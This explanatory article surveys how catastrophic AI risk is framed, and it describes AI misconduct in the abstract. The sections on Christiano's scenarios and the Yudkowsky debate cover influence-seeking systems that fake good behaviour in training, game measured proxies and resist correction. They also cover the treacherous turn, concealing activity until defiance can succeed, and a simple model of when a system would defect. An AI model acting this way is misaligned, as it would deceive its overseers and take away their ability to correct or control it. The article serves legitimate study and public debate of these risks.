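# How catastrophic risk from advanced AI is framed and communicated, and whether catastrophe is pictured as gradual or sudden

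## What catastrophe, gradual and sudden mean in this debate

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will cause mass deaths, the collapse of civilization, or the end of human control over events. The two main worries are that people could turn a powerful system into a weapon, for instance by having it design a pathogen, and that they could lose control of the system itself. The researchers, company heads and politicians who discuss these possibilities disagree about how likely they are and what the catastrophe would look like. Some picture a single event, perhaps over in days, while others picture people handing the running of their society to machines piece by piece over decades, until they can no longer take it back. People use the same few words, such as "existential", "gradual" and "doom", for all of these pictures, and this alone causes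 some of the disagreement.

### What counts as existential

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly they hurt each person. For example, car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while genocide is a local risk that is "terminal" for its victims. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also counts some nonfatal outcomes as terminal, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person.

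Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition so that the extinction had to be premature and the lost potential had to be for "desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortened the idea for general readers to risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

These definitions depend far more on whether the loss is permanent than on how many people die. Bostrom explained why with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends a history that might run for another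 billion years. Bostrom roughly estimated that loss. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, and each lived about a century, the total would be $10^9 \times 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^{16}$ lives.

In one extinction scenario in Bostrom's 2002 paper, people ask a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task) to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. Permanent collapse could follow a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild industry, because earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society could reach. Bostrom thinks it is more natural to expect recovery after a collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain what would prevent recovery.

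Disempowerment means that humans lose lasting influence over what happens to them, whether or not anyone dies. For example, AI systems might run the ministries, armies and banks while people live in comfort but can't change anything that matters by voting or protesting. Bostrom's 2002 list allows for something like this. It includes badly programmed superintelligence both among the causes of extinction and among the futures that realize only a small part of what was possible.

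A catastrophe can be horrifying even if humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom's examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years. He also observed that the Spanish flu, the Holocaust and both world wars barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. Ord likewise set aside "new dark ages" as terrible but outside his subject. The wider term "catastrophic risk" includes such harms, though laws and companies differ on how large a harm must be to count.

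The definitions are weakest in their use of the word "potential", because what counts as losing it depends on what one values. On Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a humanity that survived indefinitely with technology only somewhat better than today's would have suffered an existential catastrophe, "permanent stagnation", even if nobody ever noticed a disaster. His earlier paper went further, noting that if "desirable" refers especially to people now alive, even a smooth transition to a vastly better world eighty years from now could count as an existential failure, because almost all of them would be dead by then. Bostrom left open whether it should. Few people outside philosophy take "existential risk" to cover all this, and IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found that writers more often use the term for human extinction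 alone. A speaker who uses it to warn of disempowerment should therefore expect many listeners to think of extinction.

### Three speeds

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential disasters partly by pace. A "bang" is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "whimper", civilization gradually and irrevocably drifts until almost nothing people value remains. These labels fit the AI debate imperfectly, because a whimper happens to a civilization that has already advanced far beyond present human capacities. Humans losing their say over institutions this century would not strictly qualify. By 2013 Bostrom had dropped pace as a criterion and instead classified disasters by how far humanity develops before things go wrong. Disasters in any of these newer classes could in principle happen quickly or slowly.

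The question of whether catastrophe would be gradual or sudden is awkward because it combines three rates. The first is how quickly AI capability grows. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, might last weeks or decades. The second is how quickly people lose control, meaning the ability to correct, replace or switch off the systems they depend on. The third is how quickly people feel harm, as deaths, as poverty, or as a sense that their decisions no longer count.

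Even one of these rates can look slow and then fast to the same observer. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses the example of someone filling the dry bed of Lake Michigan by doubling the amount of water every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see. After 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. With a doubling time $T$, the share of the lake already filled at a time $t$ before the end is $2^{-t/T}$, so fifteen years before the end the lake holds about a thousandth of its water, and half of it arrives in the last 18 months. The commentary cautions against applying the example to AI, because exponential growth in a finite system has to stop and nothing guarantees that AI will follow such a curve for long. That is a fair objection to forecasting from the lake, but it doesn't change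 how steady exponential growth looks to an observer.

The three rates can also differ from one another. Suppose AI goes from matching a good engineer to outclassing every human expert within a year. Courts, ministries and family firms might still take thirty years to hand over their decisions, gradually and for convenience, until hardly anyone knew how to do the work. Capability would then have grown quickly while human influence declined slowly. Or suppose AI improves in small steps for thirty years, while power grids, hospitals and armies come to depend on thousands of similar systems. If all of those systems share a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, people could lose control in an afternoon even though capability had grown slowly.

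Harm can lag behind both. An AI system might gain secure control of the world's infrastructure in a week and keep the electricity running for years afterwards. Bostrom made a related point about whimpers: the decline may take a very long time, but near-term choices could put civilization on a course that nobody can leave later. For a government deciding when to act, the most important date is arguably when correction stops being possible, and there may be no visible damage by then. Two forecasters may have the same future in mind even if one calls the danger slow, meaning the harm, and the other calls it fast, meaning the loss of control.

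### Tipping points and thresholds

Gradual pressure sometimes produces an abrupt change. A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system shifts into another state and does not return when the pressure eases a little. For example, if a paddler leans out of a canoe and then sits up, the canoe rights itself as long as it has not tilted past a certain angle. Past that angle it rolls over, and leaning back slightly does not bring it upright.

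Self-reinforcing feedback is a common reason for such behavior, and Bostrom's list includes one example, runaway global warming. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and that warming might cause further warming until the climate reaches a very different state, as may have happened on Venus, where the temperature is about 450 °C. Bostrom classed this scenario as a bang, his term for a sudden disaster, although the gases would build up over many years. That choice is defensible, but "sudden" is ambiguous when a tipping point is involved, because a slow cause can produce a quick change of state.

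A threshold is a line that people set. The firm that rents out the canoe may allow no more than three passengers. It can vote to change that rule tomorrow, but the angle at which the canoe capsizes will stay the same. The rule may be far too cautious, or too lax because the firm misjudged the boat. Thresholds for AI include the number of deaths at which an event legally counts as a catastrophe and the level of capability at which a company promises extra safeguards. Crossing one triggers a duty, but it takes evidence about the system to show whether anything in the world has become harder to reverse. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and treat everything short of the legal line as safe.

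### Two kinds of framing

Anyone warning others about these possibilities has to choose what to stress and how to word it. Communication researchers call both choices framing, though the two work differently.

Emphasis framing means stressing some aspects of an issue and leaving others in the background. Brookings and a September 2026 Axios news explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, both treat loss of control over highly capable AI as a serious possibility. Axios opens with the death of humanity and then describes the ways it could happen. Brookings prioritizes harms it considers more urgent and advises policymakers to spend most of their time on those. Readers of the two pieces will probably come away with different priorities. They will also have learned different things, so their different priorities don't prove that either group reasoned badly.

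Equivalence framing keeps the facts fixed and changes only the wording. The classic demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 percent chose the certain option.

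Another group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Under one program 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. These programs were the same as the first group's, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. This time 78 percent chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

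They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. If $v(x)$ is the felt value of gaining or losing $x$ lives, saving 200 feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so $v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}v(600)$, and the sure gain looks attractive. Likewise, losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so $v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}v(-600)$, and people gamble to avoid the certain loss. According to the theory, people also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

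Talk of deaths made the students in this experiment more willing to take a risk, rather than more cautious. But they were choosing between two hypothetical programs with exact odds, and nobody asked them how likely a disaster was or whether they believed the person warning them. A "10 percent chance of catastrophe" and a "90 percent chance of no catastrophe" are equivalent in the same way as the wordings in the disease problem, but the experiment does not establish how much such rewording changes opinion about AI.

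### What p(doom) leaves out

People in AI circles call a number like that 10 percent a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, and nobody can check it against a record of past cases. Bostrom defended this use of probability by arguing that a cave is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave later turns out to be empty. A p(doom) can therefore be reasonable to state, but it is hard to know which outcome it refers to. Axios reported that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

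Two people can therefore agree on the figure but expect different futures. In *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nathan Barnard imagined one person who expects AI to strip humans for their atoms and another who expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. Both could report the same number, yet the measures that might prevent one outcome could do nothing about the other. People can also give different figures while expecting much the same future. A reader's comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) describes Alice, who says 90 percent and means disempowerment, and Bob, who says 5 percent and means extinction. Alice concludes that Bob is an optimist, but he also thinks disempowerment very likely and accepts it as a tradeoff of building AI.

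King's own complaint is mostly that people use p(doom) for different time frames and conditions. Some mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, others the chance over a century or two, and others the chance if someone builds a superintelligence. A person who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 20 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it came, could honestly give her p(doom) as 20 percent or as 10 percent, the product of the two. King would rather people drop the term and name the event they mean.

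How much the date attached to an estimate of doom matters depends on how quickly catastrophe is expected to unfold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that in the classic scenario, where AI advances rapidly and one system quickly gains a decisive advantage, nearly all the danger falls within a few years of human-level AI. The chance of doom soon after that point is then almost the same as the chance of doom ever. The two differ once slower routes to catastrophe are considered. Another commenter added that a person who doubts that today's language models will reach human-level AI, but expects whatever does reach it to be hard to control, might give a low probability of doom by 2030 and a high one by 2100.

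## "What failure looks like" (2019) and two ways of losing control

For decades the standard picture of AI catastrophe was a single machine that suddenly surpasses everyone. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could then build an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

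In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first AI to go through such an explosion might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI whose aims its makers would reject behaves well while it is weak, because they could still switch it off, and stops once they can't. Good behavior in testing would then be poor evidence of good aims. According to a summary of the book by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, nobody else has time to catch up.

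The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought this was probably not how things would go wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he imagined a world that already uses AI widely but has not solved "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. He described two ways such a world could fail, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". He added that with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory, and he would expect something closer to the old picture.

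### Getting what you measure

The whimper starts with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and repeat the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote gets no quick result showing whether the help was any good. Machine learning tries huge numbers of variations and keeps those that score well, so it makes persuasion much easier and good advice only somewhat easier. Christiano expected the same gap between raising profit and giving customers real value, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live good lives.

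A city's official crime figure counts only the crimes that police record. A system rewarded for lowering that figure can prevent crimes, or it can make reporting them slow and unpleasant, which may well be easier. Suppose the city has 10,000 crimes a year and the police record half of them, or 5,000. If crime rises to 11,000 the next year while the recorded share drops to 20 percent, the official figure falls to 2,200. Recorded crime has then fallen by 56 percent, although actual crime has risen by 10 percent.

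People have done something like this without AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge officers. One year New York's reported crime was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. If both figures are right, actual crime fell to 60 percent of its old level and recorded crime to 20 percent, so the share of crimes that police recorded fell by two-thirds. Clarke's figures are rough and come from a podcast. The manipulation still came out, because someone could interview the officers.

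Christiano expected such corrections to work for a while, with people noticing bad measures, improving them and banning the worst tricks. But as the systems became too complicated for anyone to follow, people would need AI to design the corrections too, and would have to judge those corrections by something measurable. Eventually the systems already pursuing the old measures would work against large-scale reform.

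Christiano thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and the machines' growing influence would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. In the end humans would still hold offices and own shares, but this would no longer give them much say over where society went.

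### Whether the whimper is a catastrophe

Nobody has to die in this story, so under Bostrom's definition it is existential only if the loss is drastic and permanent. Clarke noted that Christiano had not really explained why people couldn't reverse it, and he proposed five mechanisms. The first is competition. A police chief who gives up the algorithm sees recorded crime rise and may lose his job. Second, companies that profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. Third, honest people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since every available statistic looks good. Fourth, society comes to depend on the systems, much as it now depends on electricity, and stops training the doctors and lawyers who could take over again. Fifth, the AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores.

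Clarke's closest historical parallel is New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only people. Tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with tribes that had them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. This shows how a people can lose control through a series of individually sensible trades. But the British also used confiscation and war, so New Zealand is an odd precedent for a purely peaceful decline.

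It is even less clear how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's in which humanity still misses most of what it could have achieved. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential lost. He guessed that a failure to align AI would make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

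The most important of Clarke's mechanisms is probably the AI systems' own resistance to correction. Competition, lobbying and dependence can delay a correction for a long time, but people have sometimes overcome all three. If the AI systems also work to keep people from changing them, Christiano's "whimper" scenario starts to resemble his "bang" scenario.

### Systems that seek influence

Training keeps whatever scores well. Suppose it happens to produce a system that pursues influence, as a corrupt bureaucracy or a growth-obsessed company does. If that system understands its situation well enough, it will also score well, because good scores are how a system gets put in charge of things. Its trainers can't tell it from a system that simply does the job. If they favor systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

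Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, though the rest of his story depends on the conjecture that it would. One reason for worry is that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its trainers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might instill roughly the right aims before the system can fake them.

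At first the influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail openly. An automated company might disappear with its customers' money, for example. People would fix these small failures, and the better they did so, the fewer medium-sized failures they would see. This would be unfortunate, because a medium-sized failure might persuade governments to pay for expensive precautions.

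A simple model, which is not Christiano's own, shows why this slow build-up could end abruptly. Suppose a system expects influence worth $V$ if it keeps cooperating, $W$ if it defies people and succeeds, and nothing if it defies them and fails. If its chance of success is $p$, it does better by defying people only when $pW > V$, or $p > V/W$. If $V$ is 30 and $W$ is 100, the system cooperates until its chance of success passes 30 percent. That chance might rise from 5 to 29 percent over ten years, as armies and power companies automate, and nobody would see any change in the system's behavior. If a war or a cyberattack then added a few points, the system would defy people. Many other systems may be near the same threshold, and each one that defies people raises the others' chance of success.

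In "What failure looks like", Christiano described a dangerous condition in which people could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", meaning that many automated systems fail together. He expected this to happen during some crisis, when the first failures would make the crisis worse and cause more systems to fail. He also described a bloodless version, in which generals issue an order, the automated army ignores it, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem. This scenario is a tipping point, and also a treacherous turn spread across many systems, none of which needs a decisive advantage of its own.

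In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that this language hid what Christiano was predicting. An AI takeover of this kind would put machines in control of the world's military force, yet a Vox article had presented the essay's scenarios as human irrelevance and social breakdown. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

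He also conceded that his account of the whimper was misleading about timing. He expected dangerously capable AI to arrive only shortly before an enormous acceleration in technology, so the period in which humans were losing control "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. When asked how long people might have before a robot takeover, he suggested something on the order of a year. He thought both stories in *What failure looks like* might be over within a few years, although many readers remember it as the slow alternative to sudden takeover.

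### How fast a slow takeoff is

Christiano had proposed a test for takeoff speed in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes steady growth of $2^{1/4} - 1$, or about 19 percent a year, while doubling in one year takes 100 percent. At the 3 to 4 percent annual growth that Christiano cited for the 2010s, doubling takes roughly 18 to 23 years.

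Suppose output grows by 8, 15, 25 and 40 percent in four successive years, then by 100 percent in the fifth. Since $1.08 \times 1.15 \times 1.25 \times 1.40 \approx 2.17$, output had already doubled before the fifth year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth in the first four years were instead 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, output would have grown only by a factor of about 1.94, and the takeoff would count as fast. People living through these two histories would hardly notice the difference, because crossing Christiano's threshold does not itself bring any abrupt change.

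History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But estimates of world output that far back are largely guesswork, and smooth growth among humans is limited evidence about machines that can do research.

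The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff that passed Christiano's test in a few years would be moderate, and even the test's four-year doubling would require growth about five times as fast as today's. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

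Economic output can also be a late signal of takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If AI drives a thousandth of the economy, doubling that part adds only 0.1 percent to total output. If that part keeps doubling, overall growth could barely change for years and then jump.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

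Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected no economic boom before catastrophe. He wrote that his "mainline view" was that growth would stay at about 5 percent a year and then everyone would suddenly die. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this by text chat in September 2021, and MIRI published the exchange in a series of conversations.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the economy. Yudkowsky mostly accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but denied that it must have nearly as large an effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10 percent of our impact on the planet.

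Yudkowsky's clearest example was the nuclear chain reaction. Each generation has $k$ times as many neutrons as the last, so after $n$ generations the number of neutrons has been multiplied by $k^n$. After 10,000 generations, fewer than one neutron in 20,000 remains if $k = 0.999$, but there are about 22,000 for every original neutron if $k = 1.001$. A tiny, continuous change in a pile's design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. He thought AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

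He also argued from incentives that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it is doing will do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but can act once it is able to hide everything. Its behavior therefore changes all at once, even if its ability to conceal improved smoothly. This is very close to the mechanism behind Christiano's bang, and the two men disagreed much less about sudden endings than their labels suggest.

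Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness to a modern economy, whereas engineers will try to make every generation of AI useful. He argued that in fields with heavy investment, many competitors have already taken the easy gains, so nobody makes a giant leap with a small project. If one AI could run away in a day, he reasoned, another should have been able to do it in a month, years earlier. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about this years before, supports that view in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, pointing out that most innovation in history has been small, incremental and spread over many industries and places.

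Yudkowsky thought this assumed an unusually sensible world, in which investors have already found every promising path. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first atomic pile worked on odd prototypes, outside the areas where most money was being invested. He also doubted that useful AI would show up in economic output, because regulation holds back much of the economy. For example, a machine that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time if approval takes years.

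Yudkowsky's examples show that jumps can happen but not how often, because he chose them for being jumps. Christiano's argument is strongest where many well-funded groups are pursuing the same thing. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if AI research spending rose from 100 billion dollars to a trillion in a single year. He also said a hard takeoff was very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

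### Whether one group could still pull ahead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) questioned one reason a smooth takeoff sounds safer, which is that competitors should stay close together and keep one another in check. Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. He had heard from Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project might build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, and he put the chance that one would be able to take over at 30 percent or more.

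In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later described a serious mistake he had found in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival finds 50 a year, so the company is two years ahead. If public progress makes the rival ten times as productive and the gap stays at 100 ideas, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks. The leader would have to make a large share of the world's progress itself to stay years ahead.

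Close competition makes a decisive lead harder to keep but doesn't rule one out. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still achieve one. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company, perhaps one already controlled by its own AI, might take over a government from within through lobbying and political campaigns. By the time of the review, he thought the most plausible catastrophe might be a version of Christiano's bang.

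### What the argument settled

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's theory predicted so little that was unusual before the end. They eventually compared forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

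Google and OpenAI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, each solving five of the six problems, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability, so by their agreed scoring he earned one "bit" of credit, enough for someone who had trusted the two equally to give him twice Christiano's weight. That is modest evidence, and Christiano had warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been investing in AI for mathematical proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. The result counts against Christiano's forecast of mathematical ability much more than against his theory of takeoff.

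Christiano's output test is still open, because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. Yudkowsky's forecast is even harder to check. When they discussed a bet on growth, Christiano complained that "you don't get to win until doom". They still disagreed mostly about the period beforehand and how much warning it would give. Christiano expected that by the time very powerful AI arrived, AI would already have upended the economy and people would probably be alarmed. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would accomplish much. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, in which rich countries got most of the vaccine they needed and then did not rush to build more factories.

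## The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023

On May 30, 2023, several hundred AI researchers and executives issued a warning in a single 22-word sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, explained in a short preamble that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. For a belief to be common knowledge, each person must hold it and also know that the others do.

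David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who initiated the statement, later told Canadian members of parliament that human extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field. Researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. A worried researcher may think she is almost alone, and speaking first is risky even if she suspects she isn't. A long list of famous signatories makes speaking up much safer. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

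### What the sentence leaves open

"Extinction" is harsher and narrower than the other terms the drafters could have used. "Existential risk" would also have covered permanent collapse, and "catastrophe" would have covered far more. The meaning of "extinction" is clear, which avoids the confusion that surrounds p(doom), but the word leaves out disempowerment. Someone who mainly fears disempowerment could still sign if she thought extinction was also possible. One signatory, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has since argued that an AI catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms.

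The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so a person who expects terrorists to design a pathogen with AI could sign it, and so could someone who expects Christiano's correlated automation failure. It also gives no date and no specific policy. "Mitigating" could mean anything from funding more research to halting development, and people with very different policy views signed. Krueger told the Canadian members of parliament that superintelligence was about five years away and that countries should immediately slow or pause AI development. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the same sentence while his company was racing to build more powerful models. He favored government licenses for the largest models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

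The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the closest the statement comes to an argument. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks drew a lesson from each, noting that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before Covid and that countries had managed to cooperate on reducing nuclear risk. The statement's word "alongside" is vague and could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it deserves a place on the same list. The center chose a strong reading for the headline of its press release, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

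### Why so many people could sign

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, and the Time article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a US congressman and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

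Hendrycks told Roose that the center had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Extra claims can quickly shrink a coalition. Suppose 1,000 researchers accept the 22-word statement, and each added claim, such as a date or a policy, loses a fifth of those who remain. After five added claims, $1000 \times 0.8^5 \approx 328$ are left.

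The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published two months earlier, is much longer, at several hundred words. It calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not stop quickly. It discusses propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". It also proposes policies including new regulatory agencies, the tracking of large collections of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

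The pause letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, far more than the statement, but Roose noted that few came from the leading laboratories. This is unsurprising, because the letter asked those laboratories to stop work on their main product, while the statement did not commit chief executives to any action. Bengio signed both, as his institute recorded in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

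The shorter text therefore drew a broader coalition at the top of the industry, but what that coalition believed is harder to determine. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The newsletter also pointed to a White House research plan that mentioned existential risk, but the statement can't have prompted it, because critics were already citing a White House strategy document of that kind on the day the statement came out.

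### How the public answered the same words

On June 2 and 3, 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults from an online panel about the statement and adjusted the results to match the national population. It estimated that 59 percent agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. Yet 68 percent worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 15 percent, while the most common answer was about 1 percent. These answers are compatible, since someone can think a disaster unlikely, rarely think about it, and still want governments to work on preventing it.

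For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample of 1,101 people and coded the explanations of the 342 who rejected the statement. An answer could fall under several themes. The most common, in 36 percent of answers, was that other problems mattered more. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. In 23.4 percent of answers, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 21.6 percent they said that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent remembered writing a school paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that everyone was still here. About 9 percent thought that people would keep AI under control, and fewer than 3 percent mentioned science fiction.

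The comparison that gave the statement its weight also drew objections. Among dissenters, 43 percent of younger people cited other priorities, compared with 28 percent of older people. Many people named climate change, which the statement omits. David Moss, who wrote up the results, cautioned that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. He also said that someone who rejects the comparison with nuclear war might still support action on AI. The answers are therefore not enough to show that more people would have agreed with a version without the comparison.

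Other polls that used the sentence got quite different totals. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 70 percent of the 1,001 US voters YouGov surveyed between July 18 and 21, 2023, agreed. The institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for AI regulation. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024) found that only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. In Britain, Public First's *AI Safety* found that 48 percent agreed and 12 percent disagreed. A UK government survey of several countries, which used almost the same wording, found agreement ranging from 40 percent in Germany to 56 percent in South Korea.

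The two American polls, taken six weeks apart, differ by 11 points, but their methods differ too much to show that concern rose. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap, since the YouGov poll had a margin of 3.3 points and Rethink Priorities' larger sample would have a smaller one. But one poll covered adults and the other voters, and the treatment of neutral answers matters a lot. Excluding everyone who took no side in the Rethink Priorities poll raises agreement to $59/(59+26)$, or 69 percent, almost the same as YouGov's figure. The same calculation raises British agreement from 48 to 80 percent. The share who agree is therefore hard to compare across countries unless the polls offered the same options for not taking a side.

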